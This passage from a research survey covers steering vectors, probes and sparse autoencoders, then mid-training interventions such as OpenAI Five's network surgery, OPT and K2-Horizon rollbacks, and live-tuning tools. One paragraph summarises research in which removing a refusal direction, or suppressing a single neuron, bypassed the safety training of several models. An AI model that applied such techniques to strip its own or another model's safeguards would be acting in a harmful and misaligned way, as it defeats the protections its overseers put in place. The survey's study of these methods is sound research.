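| Raising 20 sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | Random features: 0 corrected, 0 lost |
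| "Activation patching" at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None |
| "Truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None at this strength |

The last two methods are nearly the same. Both add the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, but at adjacent layers. At strength 1, neither produced a net gain, and a random direction did about as well as the separator vector. At strength 5, the separator vector produced a net gain of 10 cases while a random direction produced a net loss of 6, so the vector probably carries some useful information. Its cosine with the direction separating hazardous from harmless messages was 0.50. In the worked example, a cosine of 0.50 would require a push only twice as large.

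The Steerling result looks like noise. Adjusting random concepts had as much effect as adjusting hazard concepts, and the best setting turned the hazard concepts off, which is the opposite of what should help. Almost all of Steerling's concept activations were already close to zero, so its output may depend very little on them.

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour, which they calculate by subtracting Qwen's sensitivity (45%) from the probe's AUROC (98%). These measure different things, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the messages correctly, and Qwen 70%. The scoring also lowered Qwen's figure, because a program searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version of the program raised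 Qwen's measured sensitivity to 73%. About half of the 79 hazards counted as missed were therefore not missed, and some of the apparent corrections may have been changes of wording.

The data could also have made the probe's task too easy. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient records. A detector that recognised only the source would correctly classify about 92% of the hazardous messages and 73% of the harmless ones, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The paper doesn't give a separate probe score for either source, but a lower bound can be calculated. The probe misranked about 1.8% of all pairs of one hazardous and one harmless message, and about 30% of all pairs came from the same source. Even if every misranked pair was a same-source pair, the probe still ranked about 94% of same-source pairs correctly, so source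 alone can't explain its score.

The probe may have recognised most hazards from words like "overdose" or "allergic". It read an average over all the tokens in a message, and its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. If so, the probe learned from the doctors' labels which words matter, and Qwen need not have represented which messages were dangerous.

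The autoencoder was a weak test of its method. Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 features on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. On average, 1,455 features (about 9%) were active at once, so it was barely sparse. The researchers changed 20 of the 3,695 features associated with hazards. They accept that an autoencoder trained on more data might do better. They do not report how accurately theirs reconstructed the activations. They attribute the complete lack of effect to later layers compensating for the change, but the edit would also have had no effect if it was too small or never reached the rest of the computation.

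A narrower result still holds. The best available vector corrected about a quarter of the apparent misses, although a simple classifier on the same activations made few errors.

### Why later layers may not respond

Sometimes a detector reads information that the model does not use at that point. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained probes that were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect on the answer. The prompt contained the information, so it was present from the beginning, but not in a form that a steering vector could turn into a different answer.

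In other cases, the model may reach the same output by several routes, so changing one of them is not enough. This is the usual explanation when steering a single layer fails, and Basu and colleagues offer it too, but their experiments did not test it. Steering several layers at once, as they recommend, would be a first step towards testing it.

Steering can also come too late to change behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering an agent to act more independently and ask its user fewer questions. Steering throughout reduced question-asking by 0.76 standard deviations, and steering only while the model read the prompt reduced it by 0.64. Steering only while it wrote its reply had no detectable effect. The choice between asking and acting was apparently fixed before the model produced its first word. A detector that reads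 the reply could therefore identify that choice very well, but too late for changes to the activations to alter it.

Sparse autoencoders add their own problems. Editing a feature often means replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which differs from the original even before the feature is changed. Wrong labels also cause failures. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, describe a feature labelled as references to coffee that was sometimes about beans instead, so amplifying it only sometimes made the model mention coffee.

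### Behaviours without a single direction

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, which works only if the activations for a behaviour differ from those for its opposite in roughly the same way each time. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined how often this holds, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

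Steering vectors worked on average, but they made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the individual questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun found two signs that a steering vector would be less reliable. The first was disagreement among the 250 activation differences that he averaged to make each vector. Vectors were more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. If the differences are widely scattered, their average represents few of them well. For instance, if half are (1, 2) and half are (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each of them. The second sign was overlap between the two groups of activations along the steering vector, which was heavy for the hardest behaviours.

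Even in Braun's difficult example, another linear direction separated the two groups completely. A probe would have detected the behaviour, but the groups overlapped along the steering vector, which has to connect their averages.

These signs help predict whether steering will work, but changing them does not necessarily improve it. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, the activation differences agreed much more closely, but steering did not clearly improve. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour, though the study covers only one rather old model.

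Behaviours that seem different may also share one direction. In the experiment on the 35-billion-weight model, the researchers made vectors for five traits, but every vector mainly increased autonomy and reduced deference. Someone who measured only each vector's intended trait could have concluded that the vectors were five separate controls.

Steering vectors can still do better than random disturbances. Raj's did substantially better than random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors with the same side effects on other text.

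### Predicting success from the output side

Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier activation, to look for a warning sign that steering is likely to fail, one researchers can check beforehand. At each layer, he recorded how often the lens ranked the right answer first. If it rarely does, steering along the average difference is unlikely to make that answer more probable, because the final step does not decode the concept from that direction.

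He tested this on 24 pairs of answers, such as two continents, in five models. The higher a concept's peak lens accuracy, the more strongly it tended to respond to steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering towards a continent in Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77, while steering most concepts related to odd and even numbers changed it by less than 0.01. The lens also helped to choose which layer to steer. Adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer that many researchers would try first.

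The correlations somewhat overstate how well lens accuracy predicts steering, because many concepts had a lens accuracy near zero and also did not respond to steering. Without these easy cases, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in three others. Every answer was also a single token. Behaviours like refusal or flattery have no one right word, and researchers often steer them successfully from the middle layers. Low lens accuracy is therefore a good reason to expect trouble when changing a specific answer, but not when changing the way a model answers.

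Predictions for a whole behaviour also can't identify the individual prompts on which steering will backfire. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict from a model's internal states whether a particular steering attempt will succeed, before the model finishes its reply.

### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

The same problem affects changes to the weights. ROME, which overwrites a single fact, uses tracing to find the layers where the model recalls that fact. Editing the layer where tracing shows the strongest effect seems natural.

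In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues compared how strongly tracing pointed to each layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. They found almost no relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little.

Tracing is meant to find where the model normally retrieves a fact. An edit can work before or after that place, because it only has to add a new answer strong enough to outweigh the old one. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the researchers have found where the fact is stored. Tracing may still be right about how the unedited model works.

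### Measuring interventions directly

If accuracy, angle and location are all poor guides to whether an intervention will change behaviour, researchers need to measure its effects directly. Bhalla and colleagues proposed two measures. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs in which the intended concept appears after someone amplifies it. The coherence-intervention trade-off is how much text quality falls as the success rate rises. To compare methods, Bhalla and colleagues also expressed the size of each edit as a fraction of the activation's length.

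One study tested ten simple topics, such as chess, coffee and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts and four models. Every probe was 100% accurate on both its training and test examples. But steering with the probes took much larger edits than steering through the logit lens, probably because the probes had learned things that merely accompanied the topic. The lens methods reached success rates of about 0.5 to 0.6 before the text became noticeably worse. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods. Other methods often produced endless repetition, or sentences that mentioned the topic without making sense, such as a claim that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim".

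The test favours the lens because success meant producing a particular word, and the lens consists of directions for words. The researchers could not use the logit lens at all for speaking French. AxBench also consists mostly of topics. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that instead defines behaviours explicitly and tests each at three levels of detail.

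Bhalla and colleagues also found that interventions with the autoencoder and the logit lens could both succeed even when their directions were nearly perpendicular. They suggest that autoencoder features describe what the model has read, while the lens describes what it is about to write. The finding is another reason not to rely on a single cosine, because a detector's direction may still steer the model even if it has a low cosine with one working steering vector.

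### Refusal, and using a detector as a switch

Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known case where a state can be both detected and used to change behaviour. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. According to Galeone and colleagues, the resulting direction separates the two groups, and removing it stops the model from refusing. They also describe a 2026 result by Kazemi and colleagues, who bypassed the safety training of seven models, the largest with 70 billion weights, by suppressing one neuron in each. The suppressed neuron also detected harmful requests about as well as a dedicated safety classifier.

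Training probably explains why refusal differs so much from the Norlandia case. Developers reward models for refusing harmful requests, which favours a connection between detecting harm and refusing. A model that recognises an invented country has no such connection unless something in its training created one. Llama 3.2 1B's refusals show that a model can acquire it. Galeone and colleagues' comparison of Gemma before and after instruction tuning also fits this explanation. The cosine between their two directions stayed at 0.12, but the activations moved. Before tuning, real entities looked more "uncertain" than fake ones along the detection direction, and after tuning this order reversed.

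A single direction can make a model refuse without containing all the reasons to refuse. The refusal direction was a mediocre detector of fake entities, and adding it for every question would also make a model refuse good ones. A developer can instead use one direction as a probe to decide when to intervene and another as a steering vector to change the behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker used 4,000 factual questions to test a vector that pushes a model towards saying it doesn't know. When they applied it to every question, the three models they tested abstained on an additional 18% to 44% of the wrong answers they gave inconsistently, but on only an additional 2% to 5% of those they repeated almost every time. The vector rarely produced the right answer, even when the model had given that answer in another attempt, and a push in a random direction corrected about as many answers.

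They then steered only the questions that a probe had flagged. For the same number of correct answers lost, this caught a larger share of the inconsistent errors in all three models. The share rose from 12% to 25% in Qwen, but only from 25% to 29% in Llama and from 15% to 17% in Gemma. Only Qwen passed the test they had set in advance, which required keeping most of the benefit while losing no more than half as many correct answers. Basu and colleagues suggest a simpler use for their triage probe, which is to leave the model's answer alone and send the flagged cases to a person.

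## Changing a training run without starting it again

Training a large model can take months, and developers rarely get every decision right in advance. When they find a problem partway through, they can start again, or change something and continue from the current weights. How hard it is to continue depends mostly on what they want to change.

### From a new number to a new network

The learning rate is a single number, so software can replace it between training steps. Developers can just as easily change the threshold for gradient clipping, a safeguard that shortens any gradient longer than that threshold. They can also draw the next batch from a different mixture of data.

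Even these changes can disrupt training, because the optimiser's state still reflects the old conditions. Adam, the usual optimiser for large models, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and uses it to scale the weight's updates. When developers increase the batch size, they often raise the learning rate too. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, explains that Adam's average takes a while to adjust, so for a few steps the updates are too large and the loss spikes. The delay depends on a setting called β₂. The influence of old gradients halves about every 14 steps when β₂ is 0.95, a common value for language models, but only about every 690 steps when it is 0.999.

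Developers can avoid outdated averages in the optimiser by discarding them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes changing the data mixture while training the largest, which has 375 billion weights. After 210,000 steps, the team kept the weights, discarded the optimiser's state, and raised the learning rate from almost zero to its old value over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 shortly before the change and 1.10 just after it. But the two mixtures differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show whether the change did harm.

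Changing the architecture or the format of the input is harder, because the old weights no longer fit. If a layer used to take 100 numbers and now takes 103, its old weight matrix has the wrong shape. Developers have to build a new network, decide where each old weight belongs, and choose starting values for the rest.

Data the model has already learned from is the hardest thing to change. Each batch alters the weights, and every later gradient depends on those weights, so nobody can subtract a batch's contribution afterwards. Unlearning methods, as described earlier, often hide knowledge instead of removing it. The exact remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the batch and train again without it. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but kept only about one in every 5,000 steps permanently. If they had discovered at step 200,000 that a batch at step 101,000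 was bad, they would have had to return to step 100,000 and repeat 3.4 trillion tokens of training, or 22% of the pretraining run.

Developers sometimes leave faulty data in a training run. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes to highly repetitive texts, such as one token repeated until it filled the context. The preparation software had sorted the data so that these duplicates were at the same position in every file. Removing the texts would have been difficult, and the spikes were small and isolated, so the team left the texts in and continued training.

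### Keeping the outputs the same

The safest way to change an architecture is to make the new network compute exactly what the old one did, then continue training. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.8 contributes 2.4 to the next layer. A developer can replace it with two copies that each have an outgoing weight of 0.4. Each copy contributes 1.2, so the next layer still receives 2.4. Net2Net, a 2015 method, popularized this kind of function-preserving change.

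Training changes exact copies of a neuron in step, so the network has an extra neuron but no extra ability. This happens because the copies have matching gradients. If *g* is the gradient at the point where the two contributions meet, both outgoing weights have a gradient of 3*g*, and the gradients for the incoming weights are also the same for both copies. Small random differences between the copies solve this problem.

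Another option is to add a neuron with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. If its activation is 1.7, it contributes 1.7 × 0 = 0, so the model's output doesn't change at first. But the gradient for the outgoing weight is 1.7 × g, where g is the gradient at the unit the neuron feeds into, so training can start using the neuron if it helps. If the incoming weights were also zero, the activation would normally be zero, every gradient for the neuron would be zero, and it would never learn.

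New inputs can start with zero weights too. If a layer's output is 5 and a developer adds an input with a value of 40 and a weight of 0, the output is still 5. The gradient for the new weight is 40*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, so training can begin to use the input immediately.

These methods guarantee only that the network behaves the same at the moment of the change. The next few thousand steps can still damage what it has learned.

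### OpenAI Five

The best-documented case of repeated changes to one run is OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the system from June 2018 to April 2019. It learned mostly by playing against itself, with a fifth of its games against older versions. The final network had about 159 million weights, most of them in an LSTM, a component that takes its own previous output as part of its input at each step of play.

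The team kept changing the system for several reasons. They had started with a simplified game and added items and actions over time. They also kept finding better designs for the network and its inputs. Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions, which the system had to learn because its human opponents played them. OpenAI switched to one of these versions only eight days before a match against the world champions.

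The team called its solution "surgery" and performed it more than twenty times, about once every two weeks. Many other attempts failed. After each operation, the new network was supposed to play as well as the old one and, where possible, to give each action exactly the same probability as the old one did in every game situation.

Most operations added inputs. In October 2018, for example, the network gained inputs for the time until certain creatures and bonuses would appear. The new weights started at zero, so the network at first played exactly as before.

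Doubling the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units was harder, and it increased the whole network from about 44 million weights to 157 million. The team couldn't combine random incoming weights with zero outgoing ones, because an LSTM's outputs are also its inputs at the next time step. Large random weights would have disrupted the system's play, and zeros would have left the new units identical forever. The team used small random weights instead, making them as large as possible without noticeably lowering the system's skill rating.

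Adding a new action could lower the network's skill even when the old network had been copied perfectly. A script originally controlled "buyback", which lets a player pay to bring a dead character back into the game. When the team handed this decision to the network, it did worse than the script at first. Its opponent was a copy of itself, so it began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its skill dropped. The team solved this by slowly increasing the share of training games that used the new action from 0% to 100%. If the skill rating fell, they went back and increased the share more slowly. New versions of the game often needed less care, because the old network played well enough to adapt.

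Removing parts was often impossible without changing the network's behaviour. The team therefore kept some obsolete inputs and fed them constant values.

After an operation, the team set the learning rate to zero for several hours. The software kept playing games and calculating gradients, so Adam's averages could adjust before any weights changed. These averages adjusted slowly because OpenAI Five used a β₂ of 0.999. The team also had to operate on all the saved older versions that served as opponents. If the conversion had made them play worse, the system would have trained against weaker opponents from then on.

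Deciding which weights to copy took a lot of manual work, part of which Raiman, Zhang and Dennison automated in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019). Their software traces which inputs reach which weights in the old and new networks, then compares the two maps. One version sets a single input to 1 and the others to 0, and looks for weights with a nonzero gradient. With ordinary random weights, this version found only about half of the connections because some parts of the network blocked the signal. It found all of them after the researchers made the weights positive and replaced those parts. Another version tracks the inputs with true-or-false flags and was about 24 times as fast. When the researchers added 12 inputs for each character, both versions transferred 98.68% of the weights. The researchers left open how to continue training afterwards without scrambling the transferred weights.

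The team also adjusted settings such as the learning rate during the run, usually when progress stalled. They didn't have enough computing power to test these changes separately, so they tried them on the main run and reversed the ones that failed.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It had spent about 180 days of its ten-month run training, and restarts and reversals took up the rest.

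### What the Rerun showed

From May to July 2019, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch. This run, called Rerun, used the final game version, architecture and inputs from the start.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computing, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Major surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

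A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The figures count only the processors that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the spending. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it.

Berner and colleagues estimate that without surgery, twenty restarts at two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They admit the comparison is naive, because they would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. They also wouldn't have needed to train every intermediate version to championship level.

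The repeated patching probably also did some harm, because OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower level than a fresh network, Rerun, reached with a fifth of the computing. OpenAI Five's early training under different rules may have left habits that were hard to unlearn. But Rerun also differed in having the larger LSTM from its first day and a simpler schedule of settings based on ten months of experience. To measure the effect of surgery alone, OpenAI would have had to train another network with equally good settings and put it through the same operations.

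The team worked out Rerun's design while training OpenAI Five, so Rerun could not have come first. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery if the design is already settled. While it is still changing, a sensible plan is to use surgery on one run during development and then train a fresh one. OpenAI Five and Rerun together used about 920 petaflop/s-days, only about 20% more than OpenAI Five alone.

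### Restarts and rollbacks in language models

Developers of large language models usually fix the architecture in advance, but they still intervene when hardware fails or training becomes unstable. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe how Meta trained a model with 175 billion weights on 992 processors. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and continued from the last checkpoint. These restarts were not meant to change how the model learned.

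The team also intervened deliberately when the loss began to rise out of control, usually by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They chose the checkpoint using two internal measurements. One was the loss scale, a factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic and that collapses when gradients become too large. The other was the size of the activations in the last layer. They looked for a point where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit.

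Early in training, the team also lowered the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. A gradient of length 3 then shrinks to a tenth of its length instead of a third, so one bad batch has less influence. Other attempts failed, including a switch to a simpler optimiser, which the team reversed when progress soon stalled.

Newer projects have automated many of these responses. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier K2 model, reports going back to a checkpoint only when a loss spike is wide, because narrow spikes usually disappear by themselves and every rollback wastes computing. The developers' software rolls back only if the loss stays above a lower threshold for a series of consecutive steps and exceeds a higher threshold at least once. In K2-Horizon, the loss had to stay above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceed 1.2 in at least one of them, so a sequence such as 0.9, 1.5, 0.9 would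 not trigger a rollback.

Automatic rollbacks can also get stuck. Near step 199,555 of K2-Horizon's largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there again. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run got past that point. Later restarts from the new checkpoint at step 199,500 got past it too, which suggests that the fault lay partly in the old saved state, not only in the data that followed. About a thousand steps later, the software restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before rolling back further helped. The team deliberately sets no limit on repeated restarts, because they show engineers which checkpoint needs attention.

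The largest K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks of more than 250 steps during pretraining, the longest of them 4,217 steps. The team also checked whether the gradient norm could give early warning of a spike. It rose only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun, so an engineer could not have used it to prevent one.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint may not help if the same data causes another spike. According to *COPUS*, the developers of Google's PaLM model saw about 20 spikes. Each time, they returned to a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it.

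Sometimes a team has to change a model's architecture during training. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights, trained by the open research project Marin, that developed persistent loss spikes after about 70,000 steps. The team tried stricter clipping, skipping bad steps, rebuilding the optimiser's state and switching optimisers, but the spikes continued. They then added QK-Norm, which rescales the two vectors an attention head compares so that their lengths can't grow without limit.

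Unlike the changes described earlier, adding QK-Norm alters the network's function. Suppose the two vectors have lengths of 6 and 5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. Their dot product is 6 × 5 × 0.5 = 15. If the rescaling sets both lengths to 4, the dot product becomes 8, and the head distributes its attention differently. According to Marin's log, the team kept the weights and the optimiser's state but gradually raised the learning rate again. The loss rose briefly, and then the spikes disappeared. So an inexact change can work if the network can relearn fairly quickly what it has lost.

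### Tools for live adjustment

In most of these cases, engineers had to stop the program, edit its settings and start it again. Researchers have also built tools for changing a program while it runs. An early one, TensorWatch, was mainly for observation. *A System for Real-Time Interactive Analysis of Deep Learning Training* (Shah, Fernandez and Drucker, 2019) presents it as a way for researchers to request a new measurement, such as the gradients in each layer, without restarting. Researchers could use the same connection to send commands that changed the run.

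*LiveTune* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Sheybani and colleagues, 2024) is mainly a tool for changing a training run without restarting it. It replaces an ordinary setting with a "LiveVariable", which listens for new values on a network port. The training loop checks whether the value has changed and, if so, uses the new one. A "LiveTrigger" works like a button that starts or stops a procedure once.

In tests with image classifiers on a single processor, LiveTune saved up to about a minute and 5.4 kilojoules (1.5 watt-hours) per change, because the program didn't have to load the model and data again. The energy saving is small, so LiveTune is mostly useful for saving time when somebody makes many changes to a small model.

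Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also had 18 graduate students train a small image classifier for an hour and a half. Those using LiveTune averaged 135 passes through the data and reached 85% accuracy, compared with 103 passes and 83% for those who had to restart. With groups this small, the 2-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the extra passes are what one would expect from skipping restarts. In another test, seven people used LiveTune to adjust rewards for a simple game-playing agent and did far better than participants in an earlier study. That comparison is weaker because the groups came from separate studies and had different backgrounds.

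### How Interactive Training works

A more complete system came out in October 2025. Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025), in *Interactive Training*, extend Hugging Face's widely used training software so that a person or an AI agent can control a run from outside it. A change to the learning rate goes through these steps:

1. The user enters a new value on a web page, or an agent sends it directly. The message contains the command, the value, the time and an identification number.
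2. A control server receives the message and places it in a queue for that type of command.
3. The training program finishes its current step, then runs its callbacks, which are functions that it calls at fixed points. One of them takes the command from the queue and changes the learning rate.
4. The program reports the new loss and other measurements to the server, which passes them on to everyone watching.

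The queue lets the user send a command at any time without interrupting a calculation. Other commands pause the run, save or load a checkpoint, reset a layer, start an evaluation, or change the data and its mixing proportions.

When a user loads an earlier checkpoint, the system can start a new branch and keep the old one, each with its own history. A researcher can then test an intervention by continuing twice from the same checkpoint, making the change in only one branch, and comparing the results. Repeating both branches a few times would show how much the results vary by chance.

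Zhang, Lu and Deng report three case studies, but none compares live adjustment with ordinary tuning. In one, an expert watched GPT-2 train on Wikipedia text and adjusted the learning rate by hand. The model ended with a lower loss on held-out text than one trained with a fixed schedule, in which the learning rate started at 0.00001 and fell linearly to zero. However, the researchers compared the expert with only this schedule and did not tune it. A fixed schedule with a different starting value might have done just as well. The result shows that an expert can improve on a given schedule, but not that live adjustment is better than ordinary tuning.

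In another, they deliberately set the learning rate far too high, at 0.005, and let OpenAI's o4-mini model decide at each step whether to double it, halve it or leave it alone. They gave the agent the loss history. It lowered the rate, and training recovered. Nine halvings are enough to get from 0.005 to about 0.00001. The comparison run kept the bad value throughout, so almost any sensible reduction would have beaten it. A simple rule that halves the rate whenever the loss stops falling might have worked too. They also gave the agent the loss on held-out text, which they then used to judge the result.

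The remaining case, NeuralOS, is closer to practical use. It is a model that imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next image on the screen. Its developers trained it for two months on artificial examples, then put it online and collected 746 recordings of real use over 14 days. They added these to a fine-tuning run in progress and kept updating the public version. The model got better at opening the Firefox browser and creating folders, at least in the examples shown. The improvement probably came from the additional data, and an ordinary restart with the same data might have achieved as much, but adding the data to the live run avoided an interruption.

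### Reproducing an altered run

Human intervention makes a run harder to repeat. Two experts watching the same loss curve may make different changes and end up with different models. Zhang, Lu and Deng accept this but point out that developers of large models already intervene often, as Meta did with OPT. Their system logs all commands so that others can replay them.

A useful log has to record the training step at which each change took effect, not just the time of day, because a faster machine would have reached a different step by then. It should also give the reason for the change. Suppose an engineer lowered the learning rate because of a spike at step 8,000. With different random starting weights, the spike might come at step 9,000 or not at all, and repeating the change at step 8,000 would serve no purpose. Automatic rules are easier to reproduce than an engineer's decisions. Someone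 starting a new run can apply K2-Horizon's thresholds after adjusting them to the run's normal range of losses, but can't be sure how far back an engineer would have chosen to rewind it.

Even a complete log doesn't guarantee an identical result. Large clusters can add up the same numbers in a different order each time, which causes tiny rounding differences, and thousands of steps can magnify them.

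The published records vary widely. Meta released the logbook of the OPT run. For OpenAI Five, the table of surgeries omits failed attempts and minor changes, so nobody could repeat the run from it. Rerun is much easier to repeat, because its schedule changed only four settings and OpenAI published when each change began. Developers can therefore make a result reproducible by paying for another run, even if the original run can't be repeated.

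The K2-Horizon team released logs, code, data and 380 checkpoints for its six models. They also analysed the abandoned branches, using a method from *K2-V2* that links the checkpoints leading to the final model and treats everything else as abandoned. In the first phase of the largest run, 83 spikes occurred on the path to the final model and 184 on abandoned branches. Someone who saw only the final loss curve would miss 69% of the spikes and think the run had been much more stable than it was.

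Researchers who use checkpoints to study how abilities develop also need these records. If an ability appears in K2-Horizon's largest model soon after step 210,000, the new data mixture may explain it better than the additional training.

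## How the cost of retraining limits the pace of study

Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and its developer suspects that some forum posts in the training data are the cause. Steering can show within minutes whether a direction in the model's activations produces the flattery, but not which training data created that direction. To find that out, the developer has to train the model again without the posts. Such a counterfactual training run shows what the model would have been like if one thing about its training had been different.

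One such run can mislead, because two models trained on the same data with the same settings differ somewhat if their random seeds differ. The seed is a number from which the software generates the starting weights and the order of the data. If the retrained model flatters less, the posts may have caused the flattery, or the difference may come from the new seed.

In a hypothetical experiment, three models trained with the posts flatter users in 20%, 24% and 28% of conversations, and three trained without them do so in 15%, 20% and 25%. The averages are 24% and 20%, with standard deviations of 4 and 5 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4²/3 + 5²/3), or about 3.7 points. The 4-point difference is barely larger than its standard error, so six full training runs leave it largely unclear whether the posts affect flattery. Halving the standard error would take four times as many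 runs, or 24.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this kind of noise on small AI research tasks in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments. They repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. Someone who predicted a single run's score from the experiment's true average would still have been off by at least a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. In the transcripts they reviewed, the best human experts first measured the spread between runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed.

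### Nine runs of 60 days

In another invented example, the developer wants to compare three conditions: the original data, the data without the posts, and the data with neutral posts of the same length in their place. The third condition is included because losing any forum text might have had the same effect. Each condition needs three runs with different seeds, and each run takes 60 days on the only cluster available, so doing them in sequence takes 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 days. Nine clusters would finish in 60 days but use just as much computing.

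If the developer has a checkpoint from 95% of the way through an earlier run, each branch needs only the last 3 days of training, and nine branches take 27 days.

| Design | Days in sequence | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Nine full runs | 540 | Effects too small for three seeds |
| Nine branches from the halfway point of one saved run | 270 | Effects of data from the first half |
| Nine branches from 95% of one saved run | 27 | Effects of data from the first 95%, or whether other starting weights would give the same result |
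| Nine branches from 95% of three new runs | 198 | Effects of data from the first 95% |

The short branches save compute, but they test only the effect of the posts in the last 5% of the training data. If the posts were spread evenly through the data, the model had read 95% of them before the branches began, so finding no difference between the branches would provide almost no evidence about the effect of the posts as a whole. The learning rate is also usually close to zero by the end of training, so a text changes the weights less than it would have earlier. The developer could add extra posts to one branch, but this would test whether such posts can cause flattery, not whether the original posts did.

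The research group EleutherAI used branching in 2023 with Pythia, a family of models it built for studying training. It went back to late checkpoints, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining data, and finished the training again. The altered models showed less gender bias, so late data can shift this behaviour, though the original bias may have come from much earlier in training.

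### Smaller models

With a smaller model, a researcher can keep the full design and train from scratch under every condition, with several seeds. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used small models to study why language models improved between 2019 and 2025. They chose one public training recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public dataset for each year, then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which would take about seven hours on one H100, a common AI processor, at typical efficiency.

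They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because the loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data. At the largest size, the newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Adding the separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the effects add, a researcher can test seven recipes on one data set and seven data sets with one recipe, which takes 13 runs, instead of training all 49 combinations.

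It is less clear that the 12.0 and the 3.7 hold for large models, and Patel and Han suspect that they don't. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful filtering, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Filtering hard also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. The recipes may look weaker than they are because many of their improvements keep very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that seldom occur in a seven-hour run on one processor. Both biases would make data look more important than it is at the largest scale.

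Some quantities, such as pretraining loss, transfer better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A model might then learn to flatter because it is rewarded for answers people liked, and a forecast of pretraining loss wouldn't reveal this. A small model may also never show the behaviour in question, which leaves researchers with nothing to compare.

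### Published checkpoints

Researchers who can't afford a training run of their own can study checkpoints saved during someone else's. Pythia made this common. It offered 154 checkpoints for each model, and its models were all trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers could compare models of different sizes at the same point in training. The Pythia models are weak by current standards, the largest has 12 billion weights, and none were trained as assistants. Olmo 3 is a better subject now, and the K2-Horizon team's 380 checkpoints cover much larger models.

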